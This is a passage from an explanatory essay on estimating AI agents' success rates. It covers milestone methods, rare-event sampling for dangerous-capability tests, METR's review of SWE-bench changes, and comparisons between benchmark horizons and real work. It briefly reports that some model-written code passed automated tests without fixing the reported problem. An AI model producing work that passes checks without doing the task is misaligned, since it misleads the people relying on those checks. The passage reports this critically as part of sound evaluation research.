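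They also tried estimating each step's probability as the share of proposals that the expert judged would make progress. This raised the estimate for the doubling task to 98%, but it gave only 24% for the freon task, where the real success rate was 91%.

### Starting states that are too clean

A prepared starting state can make the estimate too high. Phuong and colleagues started later runs from a human-written solution to the earlier milestones. An agent that reaches the same point by itself may have left half-finished edits in the files and wrong conclusions in its notes. Suppose an agent reaches the middle of the pipeline repair in half of its runs. From the states it leaves behind, it finishes 40% of the time, but from prepared states it finishes 80% of the time. It completes 20% of whole repairs, while an estimate from prepared states would be 40%.

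The task of modifying a program twice shows how large the effect can be. The model passed the first milestone in only seven of 100 runs, and its solutions were poor. Starting the second part from those solutions gave the estimate of 0.1%, while starting from a human-written solution gave 4.3%. To produce these estimates, the model must have passed the second milestone in more than half of the runs from the human solution and in about 1% at most of the runs from its own. Only one whole run succeeded under strict grading, so it's hard to know which estimate was closer to the true success rate.

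This problem can go in either direction. An agent may also do worse starting from a human-written solution than from its own, because it has to work with code it didn't write.

Researchers can avoid prepared states by recording milestones during whole runs. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated security tasks. In one task, an agent has to find a piece of information, take a series of other actions, and then use the information. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the information in only 6 of 15 runs, and finished 5 of those 6. In a larger study, it finished 205 of the 210 runs in which it had found the information. A test of whether it could reuse the information would have suggested that it was very reliable, because in nearly all its failed runs it never found the information.

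For the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, finding the information no longer reliably predicted finishing the task. The older model nearly always got through the later part, so anyone who had stopped measuring that part would have overestimated the newer model. A hint about how to connect to the services increased the share of runs in which the older model found the information to 95.4%, from 65.5% with an uninformative message of the same length, but it made the newer model less likely to find the information. Researchers therefore have to measure the conditional rates again for each model. Recording milestones in whole runs also doesn't reduce the number of runs needed to observe rare successes.

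### What a record without successes can certify

In tests of dangerous tasks, agents often fail every run from every milestone. Ten failed whole runs are weak evidence of safety, because the agent's success rate could still be as high as 31% at 97.5% confidence. Ten failures at each of four milestones are far stronger evidence. If every milestone is necessary and the starting states are representative, the chance of passing all four in a row is at most about 1 in 16,600 at the same confidence, because four small probabilities are multiplied together.

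Milestones give no such advantage for an agent that never fails. If it succeeds in ten out of ten attempts at each of four milestones, then at the same confidence it passes all four in a row at least 69% of the time, which is the same lower bound that ten successful whole runs give.

These limits are for a single pass through the task, but a deployed agent may get many attempts. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, work out what a record without successes says about the risk over a whole series of attempts, where each attempt is one try at one milestone. The answer depends on what a failure erases. If the agent has a small chance *p* of passing each of *k* milestones, its chance of finishing within *B* attempts is approximately

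*Bp*^*k* if every failure sends it back to the start, and (*Bp*)^*k*/*k*! if it keeps its progress.

With four milestones, 100 attempts, and a 1% chance at each milestone, the agent has about a one-in-a-million chance of finishing if it starts over after every failure. If it keeps its progress, the chance is almost 2%, calculated exactly because the approximation works only when *Bp* is small. An agent working on a computer usually keeps its files after a failed attempt, so it is often more realistic to assume that it keeps its progress.

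Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to one of Phuong and colleagues' results. In the task "Implement paper", Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. Phuong and colleagues had calculated that the chance of success in one complete run was below 1 in 2,700. They used a Bayesian method that starts by treating all success rates at each milestone as equally likely, so their limit isn't directly comparable to the 1 in 16,600 above.

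Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues instead asked how many attempts the agent could make with its overall chance of finishing staying at or below 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, forty failures guarantee this for 169 attempts using a formula, or 185 using a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps its progress, the same forty failures guarantee it for only ten attempts.

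The guarantee holds only under these conditions:

- The agent has to pass the milestones in order, with no other route to the goal.
- Every attempt counts towards the limit.
- Whatever has happened so far, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is never higher than its chance in the tests.

The last condition can fail when something about the deployment affects every milestone. Suppose a task has two milestones, and an agent passes both in the one deployment out of ten that has the software it needs, and neither in the other nine. Tests from fresh prepared states would find a 10% success rate at each milestone, and multiplying these gives 1%, but the agent finishes the task in 10% of deployments. The condition could also fail if an agent learns from its failed attempts.

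Researchers can't tell from the tests alone whether the prepared states meet this condition. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge this and present the reanalysis as a calculation that holds only if the condition is met, rather than a finding about the two Gemini models. A strong guarantee can also require an impractical number of tests. To show that the risk over a million attempts at a four-milestone task is at most 1 in 10,000, researchers would need about 1,200 failed test runs if the agent starts over after each failure, but about 16 million if it keeps its progress.

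### Starting from states the agent reached itself

Under Højmark and colleagues' strict grading, the observed rates fell within the intervals for nine of ten tasks, which is some evidence that starting runs from the agent's own states works. This method does not help with alternative routes, because the researchers still decide which milestones count.

The main drawback is the number of runs needed to collect enough starting states. If one run in ten reaches a milestone, getting 20 different states takes about 200 runs. Researchers also have to save each state completely. *Belayer* (2026), which describes a system for recovering interrupted training runs, points out that saving the text in the model's context is not enough, because an agent's actions also change files and running programs.

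Continuing many times from one saved state takes less compute than running the whole task each time. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) gives a formula for the saving. If the beginning of a run takes *C*ₚ of compute and the rest takes *C*꜀, then *K* separate runs take *K*(*C*ₚ + *C*꜀), while *K* continuations of one beginning take *C*ₚ + *KC*꜀. If each half takes an hour, ten separate runs take 20 hours and ten continuations take 11. But all ten continuations share the same beginning, so if it is unusually good or bad, their success rate will be misleading. Researchers could check for this by comparing success rates from different starting states. If the rates differ widely, they need to add more starting states rather than more continuations from each one.

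### Rare-event sampling

Engineers and physicists have long used related methods for rare events, such as the failure of a structure. Adaptive multilevel splitting, one of these methods, also multiplies conditional probabilities (*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, 2026). But it scores each sample and uses those scores to choose the intermediate levels, so nobody has to define the milestones in advance.

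Højmark and colleagues suggested adapting another such method, weighted ensemble sampling, to agents. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, have since tried it on text generation. For an agent, researchers could start 100 runs, each with a weight of 0.01, and pause them at a checkpoint. Suppose ten runs look promising. The researchers copy those until there are 50 and divide their total weight of 0.10 equally, so each has 0.002. They keep 50 of the other 90 runs, chosen at random, and divide the remaining weight of 0.90 equally among them, so each has 0.018. If five of the 50 promising runs finish the task and none of the others do, the estimated success rate is 5 × 0.002, or 1%.

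The estimate is right on average no matter how the researchers group the runs. If an agent finishes by a route that looked unpromising, its run still counts and carries a larger weight. This avoids the error that made Højmark and colleagues' milestone estimates too low.

The estimate's precision depends on whether researchers can recognise promising runs. Liu and colleagues estimated how often a small model would write a toxic story from a harmless opening, which happened about once in 80,000 times. They grouped unfinished stories by the model's internal activity at first and by a toxicity score later. Ordinary sampling would have needed about twice as many stories to be as precise as the best version of this method. Grouping by the toxicity score throughout was only 0.38 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. Random grouping was 0.18 times as efficient, and 91% of its estimates were zero.

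A good measure of promise is hard to find. The ideal one would be the chance of eventual success from each point in a run. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that this chance, at the start of the run, is the success rate that researchers are trying to estimate. Training a model to predict it requires examples of success, which are rare.

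Yang and colleagues alter the model's weights to make the rare event more common, then correct for the change by giving less weight to outputs that the altered model is likelier to produce than the original. In their most easily checked tests, for events rarer than one in ten million, this method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the compute used for training. But the method requires access to the weights, and the models tested were small, with at most about 2.6 billion parameters. It would also be difficult to use on long agent runs, because the corrections for each token are multiplied together. If the altered model is 0.01% likelier than the original to produce each token, the correction over 100,000 tokens is a factor of about 22,000.

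Neither team tested its method on agents doing long tasks. To show that either method works there, researchers would have to repeat the estimate many times and find that the results are closer to the true rate than those of ordinary sampling with the same amount of computing. For weighted ensemble sampling, that amount would include the computing used to copy the files and running programs at every checkpoint.

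### Checking against a few whole runs

Researchers can also run some whole tasks and use the results to correct the milestone estimates. But Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that a correction from one task would not work for another. The real success rate, counting only final answers, was almost equal to the milestone estimate in the doubling task. It was twice the estimate in the folder task and about 30 times the estimate in the task of modifying a program twice.

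A few whole runs are better at detecting estimates that are far too low than estimates that are too high. If the milestone method correctly estimates a success rate of 1 in 1,000, the agent has only a 2% chance of succeeding even once in 20 whole runs. A single success would be a strong sign that the agent has found a route that the milestones miss. We would learn much less from 20 failures, because at 95% confidence the agent's success rate could still be as high as 14%. So a few whole runs can't show that a prepared state has made the estimate too high.

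To test for both errors, researchers could choose tasks that the agent finishes about 2% of the time. They could measure that rate to within about a tenth of its value with 5,000 whole runs, then compare it with estimates from runs that start in prepared states, from runs that start in states the agent reached itself, and from weighted sampling.

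## Does success on automatically scored tasks predict success in real work?

Researchers can measure an agent's success rate on whole tasks precisely and still learn little about how useful the agent is, because the grader may check only part of what matters. Suppose an agent repairs the sales pipeline and a program confirms that the totals match. The agent can pass this check without meeting the company's other needs, which include a script that its engineers can maintain, a repair that doesn't break other reports built on the same files, and perhaps a message asking the supplier whether the format will change again.

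Lee points out that benchmark tasks are self-contained and easy to verify, while workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks and involve other people. Sometimes it isn't clear what needs doing, and people may disagree about whether someone did it well. METR had similar doubts when it introduced time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It wrote that models could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as remote executive assistance, and that it was unclear how their growing capabilities corresponded to real-world impact.

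### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified counts an issue as resolved if the agent's change to the code passes a set of tests. In a real project, a maintainer also has to accept the proposed change, called a pull request (PR). METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the two standards. Four active maintainers reviewed changes by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and those three supply 95 of its 500 issues.

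The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by AI, of which 265 had passed the automated tests, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. METR did not tell them which changes came from AI. They either accepted each change or asked for revisions.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, even though all of them had originally been merged. METR treated this 68% as a measure of how much maintainers' decisions vary and divided the models' acceptance rates by it, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted rates were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

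Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The models passed the tests on about 56% of the issues, but maintainers accepted their changes on about 21%, so maintainers rejected a little over 60% of the changes that had passed. If the company's engineers were as strict about model A's 45 successful pipeline repairs, they would keep about 17.

The size of the adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 47 changes. The 95% interval for the human acceptance rate runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's own intervals don't include this uncertainty. Across that range, the models' adjusted acceptance rate would vary from 26% to 39%. Even 39% is well below 56%, so the tests overestimate acceptance. The tests rarely rejected valid work. Maintainers looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue on which the tests had done so.

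Some of the refused changes worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, or passed the tests without fixing the reported problem. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 issues, nine more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its changes. The main improvement was that changes which would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. GPT-5 passed on 61 issues, one more than Opus 4, but METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

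METR does not claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments, and METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The maintainers who reviewed the code ignored the absence of new tests, which favoured the models because a project would normally require them. But the maintainers may have recognised some of the human-written changes, which would make the models look worse by comparison.

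The study also found what METR calls weak evidence that the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than adjusted acceptance (standard error 5.5). The difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) if the comparison includes only models that were the best at their release. In one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than the test scores.

The 9.6 points could arise even if newer models' passing changes are just as acceptable as older models'. The models' test scores rose from 32% to 66% in about 15 months, or roughly 28 points a year. If maintainers had accepted the same share of every model's passing changes, adjusted acceptance would have risen by about 16 points a year, 12 fewer than the test scores. The gap would have widened because there were more passing changes to refuse. So the data are consistent with adjusted acceptance being a fixed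 fraction of the test score, which a forecaster could correct for.

### Objections to METR's tasks

Witkin raises similar doubts about METR's own tasks in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that time horizons are almost no guide to whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He starts from differences that Kwa and colleagues had themselves listed between their tasks and real work. In their tasks, for example, a single mistake rarely does much harm, and little changes in the environment unless the agent changes it.

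Kwa and colleagues used 16 such factors to give a "messiness" score to each task that takes people a minute or more. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks this should have been METR's main result. However, the result is for models from early 2025, when the longest 50% horizon was about an hour. If the messier tasks also take longer, their length explains some of the low success rate. Kwa and colleagues also found that models were improving at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks, which suggests that messiness lowers success without slowing progress.

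Witkin also worries that models may have seen the answers. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplies most of METR's longer tasks, have public solutions. He could identify 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks in METR's original suite. Eleven of these had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks. In METR's later check on Claude Opus 4.6, leaving out the public tasks shortened the 50% horizon by about 40%. The reduction matters to someone who needs the horizon's actual length, but it is small compared with the growth in horizons since 2024.

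Witkin's most serious objection is to the human completion times. METR used 286 successful attempts on 97 HCAST tasks, about three per task, by engineers it had recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks. Witkin argues that nobody can generalise from so few people to software engineers as a whole. He also objects that METR paid them by the hour, which rewards working slowly.

The pay scheme also rewarded speed. According to Witkin, an engineer who completed a task got a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average time everyone took. The fastest engineer got a further bonus of their full hourly rate times that average. On a task that takes four hours on average, an engineer paid $80 an hour would earn $480 for finishing in four hours, $560 for finishing in five, and $720 for finishing first in three. So engineers who expected to be the fastest had a reason to hurry,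 but the others had a reason to take longer.

METR's horizons are too long if engineers took longer than they needed to, and too short if people from METR's network are faster than most engineers. But the trend would be wrong only if the error changed with task length, for instance because engineers had more opportunity to work slowly on eight-hour tasks than on ten-minute ones. Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that one of the chart's creators has replied to criticism of the method and believes the central findings withstand it.

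### Tasks that need judgement

Some differences between benchmarks and real work may be harder to correct for, because developers train models on work that a program can check. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and its developer's software strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This is easy when a test or a known answer can identify a success, but much harder when the task is to choose a research direction and nobody will know for a year whether the choice was good.

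Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. If so, the gap between benchmark scores and performance on other work would widen as developers train more on tasks with easily verified answers, and past comparisons of the two would be a poor guide to future ones.

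METR's November 2026 update included both kinds of task. In it, Kinniment and colleagues evaluated public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

In one of the judgement tasks, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs, and its employees reportedly considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

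These results support the idea that judgement lags behind coding, but they can't show by how much. A count of useful designs leaves out those that needed only small changes. The count would also be easier to interpret if we knew what share of human designs the same researchers would have found useful, just as the maintainers' refusals are easier to interpret once we know that they refused a third of the human-written changes. A single round of tests also can't show whether models' judgement is improving more slowly than their coding or only started from a lower level.

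Benchmark horizons can also be too low. A METR employee wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that agents had completed some very well-specified software projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns C code into something a computer can run). The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured horizons suggested. How clearly a task is specified may therefore matter as much as how long it takes. The company should expect more from an agent that gets a description of the new file format and a full set of checks than from one told only that the sales report is empty.

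### Success rates inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish how often agents complete work done by the companies' own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates agents' success rates on research tasks, grouped by how many hours each would take a person. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

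Success rates depend heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. In a broader breakdown for August to October, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

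In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses these figures to argue that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do in real work. He calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for research tasks at OpenAI. This is higher than the company's own figure because he allows for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faults in the agents' tools. He gets about nine minutes from a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with Gemini 4 Argon.

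Naam then compares these with the 80% horizons predicted from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By Naam's calculation, the predicted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, or roughly nine and six hours. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, overestimated the horizon by a factor of more than 100. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. Google published figures for only one period, so they can't show a trend.

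A rough calculation from OpenAI's published percentages suggests that the speed of growth depends on which success rate one looks at. It treats the tasks in each group as if they all had the length in the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours), and draws METR's logistic curve through the two points:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
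| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months. It doubled about every five months, only slightly slower than the four months usually given for METR's benchmark. The 80% horizon grew by about 30%, which fits Naam's account. Success rose so much on the longest tasks that the curve of success against task length became shallower, which limited the growth of the 80% horizon.

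The 80% figures are far less certain than the 50% ones because they extrapolate from tasks that take several hours to tasks that take 15 minutes. If agents had succeeded on 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes, while the 50% horizon would have grown by only eight minutes. Success rates on short tasks would be a much better basis for estimating the 80% horizon. Anyone who concludes from the 80% horizon that progress in real work is slow also has to explain why the 50% horizon rose so fast.

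Anthropic has released less. METR spent August to October 2026 examining the company's internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The estimate is based on Anthropic's own capability index, which METR warned covers easily verified tasks and could exaggerate the real improvement. In informal polls, employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence.

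Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that might help other developers. Naam calls this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to speed up its own development so much.

### Whether the two horizons are comparable

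A benchmark horizon and a horizon from a company's records can differ even if the agent is equally good at both kinds of task, partly because they may be based on different people's working times. METR times newcomers to a project, while a company may estimate how long a task would take its own staff. In Kwa and colleagues' comparison, insiders were 5 to 18 times as fast as newcomers. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates describe experienced insiders, a correction of that size would reduce Naam's factor of 33 to about 2 to 7, and his factor of 41 to about 2 to 8.

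Naam acknowledges this difference, which he puts at up to tenfold, but argues that the gap is much larger. However, his benchmark figures are forecasts from the index, not horizons that METR measured. Earlier forecasts of this kind were too long or too short by nearly a factor of two. A forecast twice as long as the actual horizon, combined with a tenfold difference in working time, would account for a factor of 20 even if the agents did no worse on real tasks.

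This correction makes the two numbers comparable, but it doesn't change how useful the agent is. An agent that completes a job saves a company only the time the company's own engineers would have spent on it.

Defenders of the benchmark can also say that real tasks depend on context that nobody wrote down. A researcher who asks an agent to rerun last week's experiment may know that one of its settings was wrong. A new employee wouldn't know this either, but could ask. On this view, some of the agents' failures result from how people delegate, and better instructions or access to past conversations would prevent them. Critics can reply that finding out what someone wants is part of the job, and an agent that doesn't ask has failed at it.

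The two kinds of record also define success differently. On METR's tasks, a grader decides whether the final result passes, while OpenAI estimates how often agents complete tasks on their own. An agent that does three hours of good work but needs someone to answer one question might not count as having succeeded on its own, although it has saved the researcher almost three hours. That question shouldn't come up on a METR task, because the instructions are supposed to contain everything the agent needs. The difference can also make real work look easier than it is, because assignments that agents appear to have completed can contain mistakes that take people considerable work to correct, as TechRadar reports.

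Tasks that no agent could complete lower the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes on a benchmark where every task is solvable, but 15% of its tasks in real work are impossible because the request is contradictory or a tool is broken. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, it has to succeed on 94% of the solvable ones, which it can do only on tasks of up to 7.5 minutes. Its 80% horizon therefore falls by 75%, while its 50% horizon falls by only 30%, to 84 minutes. Naam corrects for such tasks, but the result depends strongly on how many he assumes there are.

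None of these differences necessarily makes the gap grow. In the last example, an agent that doubles its horizon on solvable tasks also doubles both of its horizons in real work, as long as the share of impossible tasks stays at 15%. Similarly, the difference between newcomers and insiders doesn't make the gap grow if the ratio of their working times stays the same.

### A constant gap or a widening one

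If the gap stays constant, forecasters could still use METR's trend by adding a delay. A horizon that doubles every four months grows 33-fold in about 20 months, so agents would reach a given horizon in real work about 20 months after reaching it on the benchmark. If only a factor of five remains after correcting for who does the timing, the delay is about nine months.

If the gap widens, the delay keeps growing. Suppose the benchmark horizon doubles every four months and the real one every eight. The ratio between them then grows from 33 to about 93 in a year. A forecaster who assumed a constant ratio would overestimate the real horizon by a factor of 2.8 after one year and 8 after two.

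OpenAI's data can't reliably distinguish between these cases, partly because its researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. As models improve, people probably delegate harder work, so success rates can stay flat while the agents get better. Success rates also depend on the mix of tasks. Suppose half of a team's tasks are monitoring training runs and the other half are writing code for serving models. At OpenAI's success rates for these two kinds of task, the agents would complete 52% overall. If the team then gave the agents three coding tasks for every monitoring task, success would drop to about 39% without any change in the agents.

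To remove this problem, a company could save a few hundred real tasks with the files, messages and tools that were available when its researchers assigned them. It would run every new model on these tasks, and METR would run the same models on its benchmark. People equally familiar with the work would provide the human times for both sets. If the ratio between the two horizons stays about the same across models, the gap is constant. The company would also have to keep some tasks out of its training data, because otherwise models could improve on the saved tasks without improving at new ones.

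The success rates would have to cover tasks from a few minutes to several days long, so that researchers could calculate the 50% and 80% horizons without extrapolating. Researchers would also need data from many models or a long period. If real horizons double every five months and benchmark horizons every four, the ratio of benchmark to real horizons grows by only about half in a year. METR's intervals for the strongest models are so wide that comparing two models released a year apart could easily miss this change.

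Grading the same runs with both automatic tests and human reviewers would show how much of the gap comes from the scoring. METR did this for SWE-bench Verified by asking maintainers to review changes that had already passed the tests. METR suggests that a later study could compare how long agents and people take to produce a finished change, including review and revision. That would give an agent credit for work that a maintainer can fix in five minutes, which gets no credit if it fails review or misses an 80% threshold.
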